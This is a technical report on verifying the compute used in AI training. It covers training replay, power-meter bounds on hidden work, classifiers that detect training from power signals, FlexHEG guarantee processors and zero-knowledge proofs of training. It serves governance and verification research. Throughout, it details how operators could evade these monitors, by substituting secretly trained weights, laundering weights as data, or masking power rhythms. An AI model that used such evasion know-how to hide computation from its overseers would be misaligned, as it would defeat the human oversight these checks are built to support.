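Each replay of a training segment must start from the model's full state at the beginning of that segment. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 4.9 terabytes for its precise weights and the two running averages. If a run had a million steps, saving the state after each one would take 4.9 million terabytes. Saving it every 100 steps would take 49,000 terabytes and divide the run into 10,000 segments.

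Checking 300 of those segments would mean repeating 3% of the training, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations for Llama 3.1. This would take a thousand H100s 33 days at 40% utilisation. The verifier's smaller cluster would also have to add partial results in the same order as the original 16,384 chips. A government could afford this, but it is much more demanding than checking inference.

Training has another weakness that the formula doesn't show. An operator could train a better model in secret, then put its weights into the declared run at a single point. Only one segment would fail to replay correctly, and 300 random checks would have only a 3% chance of including it. The verifier should therefore also replay any segment in which the weights changed by an unusually large amount. The operator could avoid this by spreading the substitution over many segments, but random checks would then be more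 likely to find a false one.

### What a matching replay leaves open

To check which program ran by replaying it, a verifier needs reproducible numerical results but not reproducible timing. Cankaya's emulator matches an A100's results even though it runs at a very different speed. If the replay also covers the declared data and settings, it distinguishes the declared job from another job of the same length, but it does not show how long the original job took.

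Replay also doesn't establish exactly which operations the chips performed, because repeating part of the forward pass can leave the results unchanged. Zhou and colleagues were able to get bit-for-bit identical results from a run that used this kind of recomputation and one that did not. To determine the chips' total work, a verifier would also need to know the operator's settings.

Replay also does not show that nothing else ran on the chips. Any part of an accurately recorded run will replay correctly even if the chips' spare capacity was training a second model, because the second job might slow the first but would not change the bits it produces.

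Inference is a partial exception, because adding an undeclared request to a declared batch enlarges the batch, which often changes the results of the declared requests. A replay with the declared batch size would then not match. Cankaya notes that batch-invariant kernels remove this clue, so a verifier might prefer that operators not use them, even though they make results easier to reproduce. With either kind of kernel, a separate program that runs between batches does not change the declared results.

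## Power meters and how much computation they can rule out

Every operation on a chip uses energy, even if it leaves no trace in the declared results. A verifier who has replayed a declared job could therefore use an electricity meter to look for other work on the same chips.

The main advantage of a power meter for a verifier is that the operator doesn't control it. The verifier can clamp a sensor around a power cable in an existing data centre, seal it against tampering, and take readings that never pass through the operator's chips or software. Utilisation counters and on-chip clocks are part of hardware the operator controls, and timed challenges run on that hardware. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, readings from inside the chip would need tamper-resistant circuits and verified monitoring firmware that do not yet exist.

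The same paper calculates how much undeclared computation would be consistent with a correct meter reading. For Nvidia's A100 GPU, the amount is large unless the verifier also knows several things that the meter cannot measure.

### One reading, many operation counts

The paper models a chip's power as

$$P = rF + P_0$$

where F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy that each one takes. The overhead, P₀, is the power that goes to everything else, such as leakage current, cooling and idle circuits.

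Suppose a chip with an overhead of 100 watts can run either of two hypothetical jobs. Job A performs 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), and job B performs 400 trillion per second at 0.5 picojoules each. Both use 200 watts for their operations, so the meter reads 300 watts for either job. Over an hour, A performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations and B performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸, four times as many. A more accurate meter or a longer measurement would not reveal this difference.

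The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values of the numbers, where the chip fetches them from, and the supply voltage. The researchers measured the effect of the first three by running a fixed-size matrix multiplication on an A100 with 60 combinations of format, values and memory location.

| What changes | Most expensive case relative to cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integer to 32-bit floating-point | 13.5 times |
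| Values of the numbers | 1.88 times |
| Location of the data, in the chip's cache or in main memory | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 times (an estimate, not a measurement) |

The cheapest combination took 0.786 picojoules per operation and the most expensive took 19.5, about 25 times as much.

A chip's power draw depends on the values it processes because a digital circuit uses much of its energy when bits switch between 0 and 1. Multiplying zeros by zeros switches few bits. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* cites a test in which an A100 multiplied two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. It drew 67% more power on average with random values than with fixed ones, for the same number of operations. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that power depends less on the values themselves than on how much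 they change from one row or column to the next. A matrix that was half zeros took as much power as a fully random one if the zeros were evenly spread.

The overhead varies too. The A100 drew 62.9 watts before any program had started and up to 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports a similar rise from idle power when a program is open but doing nothing, from 53.7 to 80.0 watts on an A100 and from 71.8 to 121.7 watts on an H100. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) found that GPUs with a loaded but inactive job drew well above their lowest idle power in all six hardware generations it examined.

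### How much undeclared work a reading allows

The researchers call their measure of this ambiguity β. It is the largest number of undeclared operations that the reading cannot exclude, divided by the number the chip could perform at peak speed in the declared format over the same period. A β of 0.5 means the chip might have done undeclared work equal to up to half its capacity.

Two limits determine β. The undeclared work has to fit within the uncertainty about how much energy the declared job should have used, and it has to fit into the time that the declared job left free:

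$$\beta = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}) + \Delta P_0/F_{\text{max}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}},\ (1-h)\,\gamma\right]$$

Here h is the declared job's utilisation, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one of its operations could take. ΔP₀ is the width of the range for the overhead, F_max is the peak rate in the declared format, and r_hidden is the least energy that an undeclared operation could take. If the undeclared work could use a faster number format, γ is the ratio of the two formats' peak rates.

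Suppose the declared job runs at 131 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 42% of an A100's peak of 312 trillion. Each operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules in the tests, so the power used for these operations is uncertain by 143 watts. The overhead adds 41 watts of uncertainty, including an allowance for meter error. If both true values are at the bottom of their ranges, 184 watts could go to other work without the total exceeding what the declared job could draw alone.

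The undeclared operations that used the least energy were in 8-bit arithmetic, at 0.51 picojoules each. At that rate, 184 watts would power about 361 trillion operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. The chip would also have time for them, because it can do up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the declared job leaves 58% of its time free.

The same calculation gives different results at other levels of declared utilisation:

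| Declared utilisation | Limit from energy | Limit from free time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

A busier declared job makes the expected energy more uncertain but leaves less time for undeclared computation. A power meter could therefore miss the most undeclared computation at intermediate utilization, which is within the usual range for language-model training.

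The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work all use the least energy possible at the same time, and the researchers did not show that a real chip can reach all three minimums together. It also uses Nvidia's published peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers reached, the worst case would be 0.91.

To find a lower bound, they constructed schedules on another A100 and tested them against the meter's acceptance rule. Schedules with undeclared work worth up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity passed. The worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

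If the lower bound held for the thousand A100s in the first section's example, a meter reading could be consistent with 3.3 × 10²³ undeclared operations in 30 days, about as many as the entire declared job used. The researchers give no version of β for many chips, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an electricity reading alone is a poor check on a compute report.

### What would narrow the range

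Further information or assumptions reduce β. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Quantity that changes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | The starting point | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at a known clock speed | Range of 1.09 picojoules shrinks to 0.05 | 0.34 |
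| Undeclared work costs at least as much as the tested language-model layers | Lowest cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip had a job loaded throughout | Overhead range shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Running the declared work again with the same data removes most of the uncertainty about its energy use. Some remains because the verifier would use its own hardware, which might be slightly more or less efficient than the operator's. On three further A100s of the same model, the measured energy use agreed to within 2–3%, and the researchers assumed a gap of 0.05 picojoules. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for hardware from different vendors, β would be about 0.54.

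The second row of the table also depends on knowing the clock speed, because a chip's voltage normally rises with its clock speed, and a change in voltage changes the energy per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, repeating the work leaves β at about 1, hardly better than the meter alone. The researchers know of no deployable way for a verifier to observe the clock. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, since circuits give off radio waves at their clock frequency.

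The next reduction comes from assuming that the undeclared work is useful. The 0.51-picojoule figure came from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. For a more realistic figure, the researchers ran part of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on real text in 8-bit form. It used 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules per operation, depending on the shape of the input. With the lower of these figures, the same power reading allows about a fifth as much undeclared computation, but only if nobody can find useful work that uses less energy per operation than these two tests.

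They also consider a verifier who can assume that undeclared work runs in 16-bit arithmetic. This assumption reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier has also repeated the declared work. They think it unlikely that anyone would train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. That seems reasonable for the A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point format, but the assumption would be riskier on newer chips that have one.

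Ruling out a cold, empty chip narrows the overhead range and lowers β to its final value of 0.059. Most of that still comes from the overhead, and a trusted on-site measurement of the overhead would lower β to 0.030.

For a job at 40% utilisation, the EU's 30% margin is equal to 0.12 of the chips' capacity. At that utilisation, β is about 1.1 if the verifier knows only the format, and 0.30 after the declared work has been repeated. β falls within the margin only if the verifier relies on the assumption about how much energy undeclared operations use.

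Every row of the table also assumes that the declared work ran, which the verifier has to establish by other means, such as replay. Unlike the EU figure, β includes recomputation. The researchers tested only A100s and took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, which they trusted for laboratory purposes. An external meter would also pick up cooling and power conversion losses, which would widen the range. The researchers couldn't fix the clock speed, so a wider range of speeds could make β larger than they calculated.

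### Recognising training from its electrical pattern

A verifier might find it easier to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. A training job's power draw changes in a regular pattern as the chip computes, adjusts the weights and starts again. Running a finished model produces a different pattern.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, placed a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at about ten million samples per second. The recordings covered 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, in both training and inference, and 25 other activities, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

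The classifier was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. It first separated recordings of AI work from other recordings, then separated training from inference. On models that were not in its training data, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight, was 0.955. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power between stretches of arithmetic when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that depends mainly on memory speed.

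Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, so a verifier could use a much slower and cheaper recorder. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples per second.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training in which an uncooperative operator used one of four strategies. A classifier that had not been trained on the strategy being tested detected at least 99% of the recordings for three strategies and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%. All the recordings came from a single GPU, so the results may not apply to other chips.

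In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried the same task without a probe. They used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Over about 117 hours of GPU time on nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. In the hardest tests against uncooperative operators, it detected between 43% and 87% of training.

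This approach is cheap and covers far more kinds of hardware, but the readings pass through the operator's software. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if special hardware protects the readings from falsification. An external probe avoids that problem but requires physical access to every GPU the verifier wants to monitor.

Even a small error rate would create a lot of work for inspectors. A day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so if 3.06% of them produced a false alarm, one GPU that never trained anything would raise about 88 alarms a day. A verifier would have to combine many readings before investigating.

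### Learning only the declared work

Kimpson tested a monitor that combines readings in this way. It also needs no examples of training, because it learns the electrical pattern of the declared work and checks whether the current differs from it. It raises an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows look unusual.

The 23.4 hours of recordings came from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The monitor learned three kinds of declared work (idling, reading prompts and generating text) and then flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training by uncooperative operators. In a separate test lasting most of a day, it detected all 188 undeclared episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

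Most of those 8.8 hours were idle time. Less than half an hour was declared text generation, which is too little to rule out a false alarm rate as high as about six per hour during such work.

The monitor also depends heavily on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling and prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. A verifier would notice this immediately, but with a different error in the reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

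A verifier can catch such an error by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of the known training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Kimpson warns that this check can miss subtler errors, so the verifier should also supervise the reference recordings and spread them over several days. With a reference from a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

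An alarm from this monitor means that the work is undeclared, but the work may not be training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every change to the weights and so produced no new model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation.

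### One meter for a whole data centre

Placing a probe on every GPU would be expensive, so the team that defined β also studied a single meter for a whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of large training runs. In such a run, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, usually about once a second, and power drops during the exchange. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so the researchers used a method from sonar that tracks a slowly changing frequency.

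In tests on simulated power readings, the method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs over five-minute periods and raised false alarms in 1% of the periods that contained inference instead.

The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because each reading covered about one complete cycle of computing and exchanging, and the high and low phases cancelled out. A verifier would have to check the reading rate and averaging time before relying on a data centre's existing electricity meter.

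The researchers also simulated eight strategies that uncooperative operators could use to try to evade detection. The most effective one escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring caught 87% of runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In a small training experiment, that strategy needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

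The main weakness is that none of the power readings came from a real data centre. The training power model follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and had no facility data to check it against. Harmless equipment can also produce a similar rhythm. For example, an A100's own power management caused a regular fluctuation at 0.31–0.45 cycles per second, within the range the method searches.

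Normal engineering can also weaken the signal. Google Cloud describes a TPU compiler that spreads the chip's activity more evenly over time, because large power swings cause problems for its data centres. A training run on those chips might have a much fainter rhythm in its power draw, even though its operator isn't trying to hide anything.

### Why recognising training does not count operations

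Two training runs that each take one step per second have the same rhythm in their power draw, even if one uses 1,000 chips and the other uses 10,000. The number of operations in a step depends on the model and the amount of data, and a verifier can't infer either from the rhythm.

The single-GPU methods discard even more of this information. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure the average power that the β calculation needs. Their classifier and Kimpson's monitor also ignore the overall strength of the signal. An operator who correctly declares a training run but reports only half of its operations would pass all of these tests. Kimpson and colleagues write that a verifier would need the total energy to determine how large a run is, but using total energy brings back the uncertainty that β measures.

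Recognising training from power readings can still be enough when a run is far above the reporting threshold. Suppose an operator declares only inference on a cluster the size of the one used for Llama 3.1, but a meter shows 68 days of training. Even at 20% utilisation, that run would be well above the EU threshold, so the verifier would know a report was missing without an exact count of operations. For a run near the threshold, the verifier couldn't tell whether a report was due without knowing the utilisation.

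### Whether a fixed schedule would narrow the range

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of β for Groq's chip or any other chip with a static schedule, so what such a schedule would add to a meter reading can only be inferred from the chip's design and from tests on other hardware.

Groq has long presented predictable power as an advantage. Its *Determinism and the Tensor Streaming Processor* states that knowing what happens in each clock cycle allows power to be predicted precisely. WikiChip Fuse's *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute* reports Groq's position that the compiler determines the chip's power behaviour in advance. A patent on USPTO.report describes a compiler that delays instructions to keep power below a limit. None of these sources gives a measured prediction error.

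Research on other chips supports part of the idea. *Capstone* (2026) describes a compiler that estimates power while it arranges a program on a grid of 512 small units. Its figures for each component's energy use come from detailed circuit simulations, so the results show that a compiler can make such estimates, but not how closely they would match a finished chip's power use.

The schedule would settle several unknowns in the declared job, because it lists the busy and idle cycles, the number format, and the memory that each value comes from. But the A100's β of 1.16 already assumes a known format, and the location of the data changed the energy by only 4%. Removing that 4% would lower β to about 1.11.

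Most of the remaining range comes from the values, which the compiler doesn't know. They don't affect the running time of Groq's chip, but they do affect how many bits switch. Experiments on FPGAs show that values affect power use even when the circuit and its timing are fixed. *I Know What You See* (2018) reconstructed images of handwritten digits from an accelerator's power use. *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (2021) recovered all the weights in a 3 × 3 systolic array from 40,000 power recordings, and *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes later work that recovered audio. A very detailed power recording could therefore expose the private data that the operator wants to protect.

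Knowing which cycles should be idle would be of limited help, because meters are slow compared with chips. At 900 MHz, Groq's chip goes through 90 cycles between two samples of Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. A building meter that takes 20 readings per second would average 45 million cycles into each reading. A verifier could compare the expected and measured power over longer phases of a program, but could not check whether a particular cycle was idle.

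A fixed schedule could help more with estimating the clock speed. Unless the verifier knows that speed, repeating the declared work is of little use. Dividing a program's known cycle count by its running time gives only a lower limit on the speed, because the chip may have spent part of the time on other work. The voltage may also vary independently of the clock speed. A Groq patent listed by Justia describes a controller that adjusts each chip's supply voltage, starting from a profile of the program's power use.

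Groq's first chip does 8-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on the A100. A declared 16-bit job that used 80% of the peak rate would therefore leave time for undeclared 8-bit work equal to 0.8 of the chip's 16-bit capacity, twice the A100's figure. The energy limit might be tighter, but nobody can calculate it without measurements, because the schedule doesn't show how much energy an undeclared program would use.

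The most useful experiment would be to run one compiled program on the chip with zeros, random numbers and ordinary text, at a fixed clock speed and voltage, and compare the energy used. On the A100, the input values changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. If the factor on a scheduled chip were 1.1 and everything else matched the A100, the worst-case β would fall from 1.16 to about 0.43 without anyone having to repeat the declared work.

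## Two designs for recording the compute of a whole training run

A compute threshold applies to the total operations used for a model, which no check on a single chip or training step can establish. Those operations are spread over thousands of chips, several weeks and many restarts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that 54 days of Llama 3 training included 466 interruptions. It also describes two ways to hide a large run from ordinary bookkeeping. A developer could declare that 80% of a data centre is running finished models while using all of it to train a new one. It could also present consecutive parts of one long run as unrelated runs.

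Two designs are meant to record a training run's total compute. One attaches a trusted processor to the accelerators, and the other uses cryptographic proofs about randomly chosen training steps.

### A trusted processor beside the accelerator

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a small computer called a guarantee processor to each accelerator or group of accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing both in an enclosure that protects them from tampering, and publishing the processor's design so that rival states could look for hidden weaknesses.

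In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which encrypts outgoing data so that only approved processors can read them. Engineers could build the guarantee processor into the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre.

The operator declares the work as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the data that pass between them. The operator can declare the whole graph in advance if the program's steps never depend on the data. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determine which experts are used, so the operator would have to declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor checks the declarations by recomputing random parts of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's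 Blackwell GPU.

Storing the full graph on every processor would be impractical. Petrie and Aarne estimate that one accelerator produces about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, so 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte per second. To total the compute, each processor can instead keep a short log of operation counts and attach it to every result it sends. These logs trace the final weights back to the random initial weights, and the sum of their counts is the training compute. A processor can then sign a statement that the total is below a limit without revealing the exact figure.

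### Adding up without counting twice

Suppose four nodes, A to D, work on one result, and each has its own guarantee processor. Node A performs 4 units of work (a unit might be 10²⁰ operations) and sends its result to B and C. B performs 3 units, C performs 2, and both send their results to D, which performs 1 more. If each node passed on a single total, D would count A's work twice, once through B and once through C.

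| Node | Own work | Single total | Log with separate sources | Sum of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | A 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | A 4, B 3 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | A 4, C 2 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 7 + 6 + 1 = 14 | A 4, B 3, C 2, D 1 | 10 |

The correct total is 10. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each log lists the sources separately. When a node receives a log, it adds any sources missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for each source that appears in both. If D sends its result back to A and A performs another 4 units, A's entry rises to 8 and the total to 14. When A next sends data to B, B replaces its old entry for A with 8.

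Training needs this precaution because the nodes exchange results at every step. If two nodes repeatedly swapped single totals and each added the other's to its own, the totals would double each time. After 40 exchanges they would be about a trillion times too high, even if neither node had done further work.

Each accelerator starts with empty memory, a new session number and a count of zero. Saved weights can carry a signed log, so a run that restarts from them keeps its earlier total. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log with a million sources would take about 30 megabytes. If all 16,384 GPUs in the Llama 3.1 cluster got new session numbers after each of the 466 interruptions, the log would have 7.6 million entries and take about 230 megabytes. That is a lot to attach to every message, so the processors would probably have to merge older entries.

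The log counts everything an accelerator did before it sent a result, including recomputation and unrelated tests, so it is closer to a count of hardware operations than to the EU figure. It can also miss work by nodes that never send a result. If one node generates 90 samples of synthetic data and rejects them all, while another generates the 10 that the developer keeps, the EU rule counts all 100 samples, but the log omits the first node's work if that node sends nothing.

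The total also depends on an accurate count at each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would get the count from the chip's program code, its performance counters, or its power use. An operator might falsify the performance counters, and power use gives only a wide range for the count.

### Work that enters disguised as data

An operator could train a model elsewhere and bring its weights into the cluster as "training data", so the log would omit the earlier training. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering and suggest two defences. Auditors could inspect incoming data and approve their fingerprints, or the system could accept large amounts of unexplained data only after a delay.

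For example, the system might stop every run at 10²⁶ operations and delay outside data by three months. To reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting from smuggled weights, an operator would need ten runs and would spend more than two years waiting between them. The delay would also affect honest developers who need recent data, unless auditors could approve that data quickly.

### The engineering still to do

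Petrie and Aarne divide the development work into projects that a third party could fund with $10 million to $100 million.

| Task | Estimated effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt a tamper-evident enclosure to AI servers | 2–10 |
| Study whether existing network controllers could serve as guarantee processors | 2–4 |
| Design an open-source guarantee processor | 10–40 |
| Create a language for declaring computations and a system for checking them | about 20 |
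| Write tools that translate existing accelerator programs into that language | about 4 |
| Develop basic checks, such as an operation total | 4 |
| Develop checks for more complex properties | 10 or more |

Without the last task, the total is 42 to 82 person-years. Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that deployment could take two to four years if the processor proved easy to fit to existing hardware. If chip designers had to build it into new accelerators, those accelerators would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development.

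The enclosure is particularly difficult to secure because a modern accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and an attacker can get in through the cooling openings. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. For verification, it may be enough if inspectors can see that someone has opened an enclosure, since an operator would struggle to tamper with thousands unnoticed.

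When Petrie and Aarne wrote, a prototype could already take detailed power measurements, but it did not demonstrate the full system of receipts. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip operation counting as a plausible idea without a working prototype. It also called the effect of a guarantee processor on the accelerator's speed an open question.

### A zero-knowledge record of training

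A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes using such proofs to verify a training run. The design needs no new accelerator, but it needs trusted equipment on the network.

Before training, the operator publishes commitments to the training data, the initial weights and a specification of the training program. The specification lists the model's layers, its number formats and how the chips exchange data. The operator keeps the specification private, so the auditor sees only its fingerprint.

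The commitments to data and weights use a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of many items in pairs until one fingerprint remains. The operator can later prove that a particular number was among a billion others by supplying only about 30 fingerprints from the tree.

The auditor then chooses random items from the committed dataset. The operator trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the specification. This first proof connects the published commitments to an actual computation.

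During training, the chips fingerprint six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they process about 35 gigabytes of these results per step. The fingerprints form a chain, so the operator cannot change one without changing all the later ones.

The operator could still invent a consistent chain for a computation that never ran on these machines. To prevent this, the auditor installs network taps, devices that copy and fingerprint the traffic between nodes. A cheaper version uses programmable network cards that sign their own records, but the auditor then has to trust the cards' software.

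### Proving a sampled step

The auditor commits in advance to a secret number that determines which steps to check, and reveals it only after the operator has completed the chain. For each of these steps, the operator loads the saved weights, repeats the calculation and proves that selected results are correct.

For example, node 1 might perform the first section's matrix multiplication and send the product to node 2. The auditor selects the top-left entry of the product. The operator privately enters the row (1, 2, 3), the column (7, 9, 11) and the result, 58, into the proof program. The program checks that the row was in the committed input, the column in the committed weights and the 58 in the committed output. It also checks that 1·7 + 2·9 + 3·11 = 58 and that the tap recorded 58 in the right place in the message to node 2. The auditor learns that the checks passed but doesn't see the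 numbers.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check 4,605 randomly chosen entries of a matrix, which is almost certain to expose an error affecting at least 1% of the matrix's entries. Proving every multiplication in a large model would be far too slow. The quick matrix test that Monfared and colleagues use doesn't work here because it adds the numbers in a different order, and rounding could make it reject a correct result.

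They estimate that proving a single operation would take about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs and cost $12. Proving a full training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take seven hours and cost $14,000. Their suggested mixture of small and large checks would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. These estimates assume a proving speed that they say may be optimistic.

### Turning a compute limit into a checked condition

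The operator can include a maximum number of operations, F_max, in the commitments. Each step proof then carries a running total, F_t:

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + F_{\text{step}}, \qquad F_t \le F_{\max}$$

The number of operations in a step, F_step, comes from the private specification. If Llama 3.1's training had consisted of a million equal steps, each would have added 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, step 263,158 would take the total over the limit, so the operator could not produce a valid proof for that step.

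The running total is close to the EU figure because it comes from the specified training method and can leave out recomputation, which FlexHEG would count. The two designs' totals could therefore differ by a third for the same run, even if the developer is honest.

An operator who wanted to stay below the limit would have to misstate something that determines the total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four possibilities:

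| What the operator understates | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Width of the layers | The weights don't fit the committed shapes |
| Number of layers | The gradients don't match the declared depth, and the nodes exchange too much data |
| Amount of training data | Some batches contain text that isn't in the committed dataset |
| Number of steps | The taps record more exchanges than the declared steps require |

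If an operator secretly used twice the data it declared, seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding some of the undeclared data. Checking only for these four tricks would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000.

Computation done before the committed run is harder to detect. The proofs show that training started from the committed initial weights, but they do not yet show that those weights were random, so an operator could start from a secretly trained model with the running total at zero. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave a proof of where the initial weights came from to a later version. The running total also omits the computation used to produce any synthetic data in the dataset.

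As with replay, random checks would probably miss a few well-placed false steps, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim to detect large-scale cheating, not to prove that every step was correct.

### Measurements and estimates

The measurements come from training a Llama model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s. Making the results repeat exactly added 1.6% to the training time for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. The other figures in the table are estimates.

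| Cost or duration | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism, as extra training time | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on the 7-billion-parameter model |
| Fingerprints of intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for a faster routine than the present one, which adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storage of weights from the last 100 steps | 81 terabytes, less than 0.1% of the budget | Estimated for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Total added to training | about 2–10% | Estimated for Llama 3.1 405B |
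| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Estimated |

The 2–10% total is extrapolated from a measurement on eight GPUs to a run that used 16,384. It also leaves out a common arrangement in which the GPUs in a server split each layer and combine their results. With current software, making this exchange of results deterministic reduces its bandwidth by at least 64%, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say could make each step take 6–10% longer. They expect most of the delay to overlap with other work and propose a faster routine, but they have not tested either on a full system.

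The storage estimate is also low, because it covers only the 16-bit weights. Repeating the update at the end of a step requires the model's full training state, which would take about 490 terabytes for 100 steps. To check older steps, an auditor would need the operator to keep the training state from all of them or to replay the training exactly from saved points.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has produced one, and their first target is a model with a million parameters. If that proved impossible, they would have to redesign the method. A 36-month schedule seems ambitious when such a basic part is missing.

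They chose cryptography partly because they expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. That estimate includes designing, certifying and installing new chips, while Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years is based on their assumption that engineers can adapt existing network hardware. The zero-knowledge design may still face hardware delays, because its stronger version needs a trustworthy tap that can fingerprint at least 400 gigabits per second, which is another open problem.

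### Training that the proofs don't cover

The zero-knowledge design covers the main training run of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres. For a mixture-of-experts model, the operator would also need to commit to the router's choice for each token. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates, so the operator cannot commit to all the data beforehand.

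Mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning are common in leading models, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard support for them as an extension of the same method. For reinforcement learning, they suggest starting with training on mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can decide whether an answer is correct.

The taps also miss traffic between GPUs in the same server, so no independent device records it, although the proofs can still check the committed results of those GPUs. FlexHEG would miss similar traffic if its guarantee processor were only in the network controller. A guarantee processor for each accelerator, with control of all that accelerator's connections, would cover this traffic but require deeper changes to the hardware.

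### What a fixed schedule would change

Neither design has a version for Groq's chip, but the chip's documented behaviour suggests how each could use it.

For FlexHEG, the main benefit would be a better local operation count. The guarantee processor could store the compiled schedule, check that the chip received those instructions, and add the scheduled number of operations to its count each time the host launched the program. It would not need performance counters or power readings. The schedule would also show how much work the chip had finished when it sent each result. On other chips, Petrie and Aarne add an allowance to the receipt for work done while a message is being sent.

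The processor itself would have to keep to the schedule, because if encryption delayed a message by a varying number of cycles, the receiving chip would take in the wrong data. The compiler would need to account for the exact delay and reserve time for the receipts. The system would still need the secure enclosure, a trustworthy count of program launches and a check on outside data.

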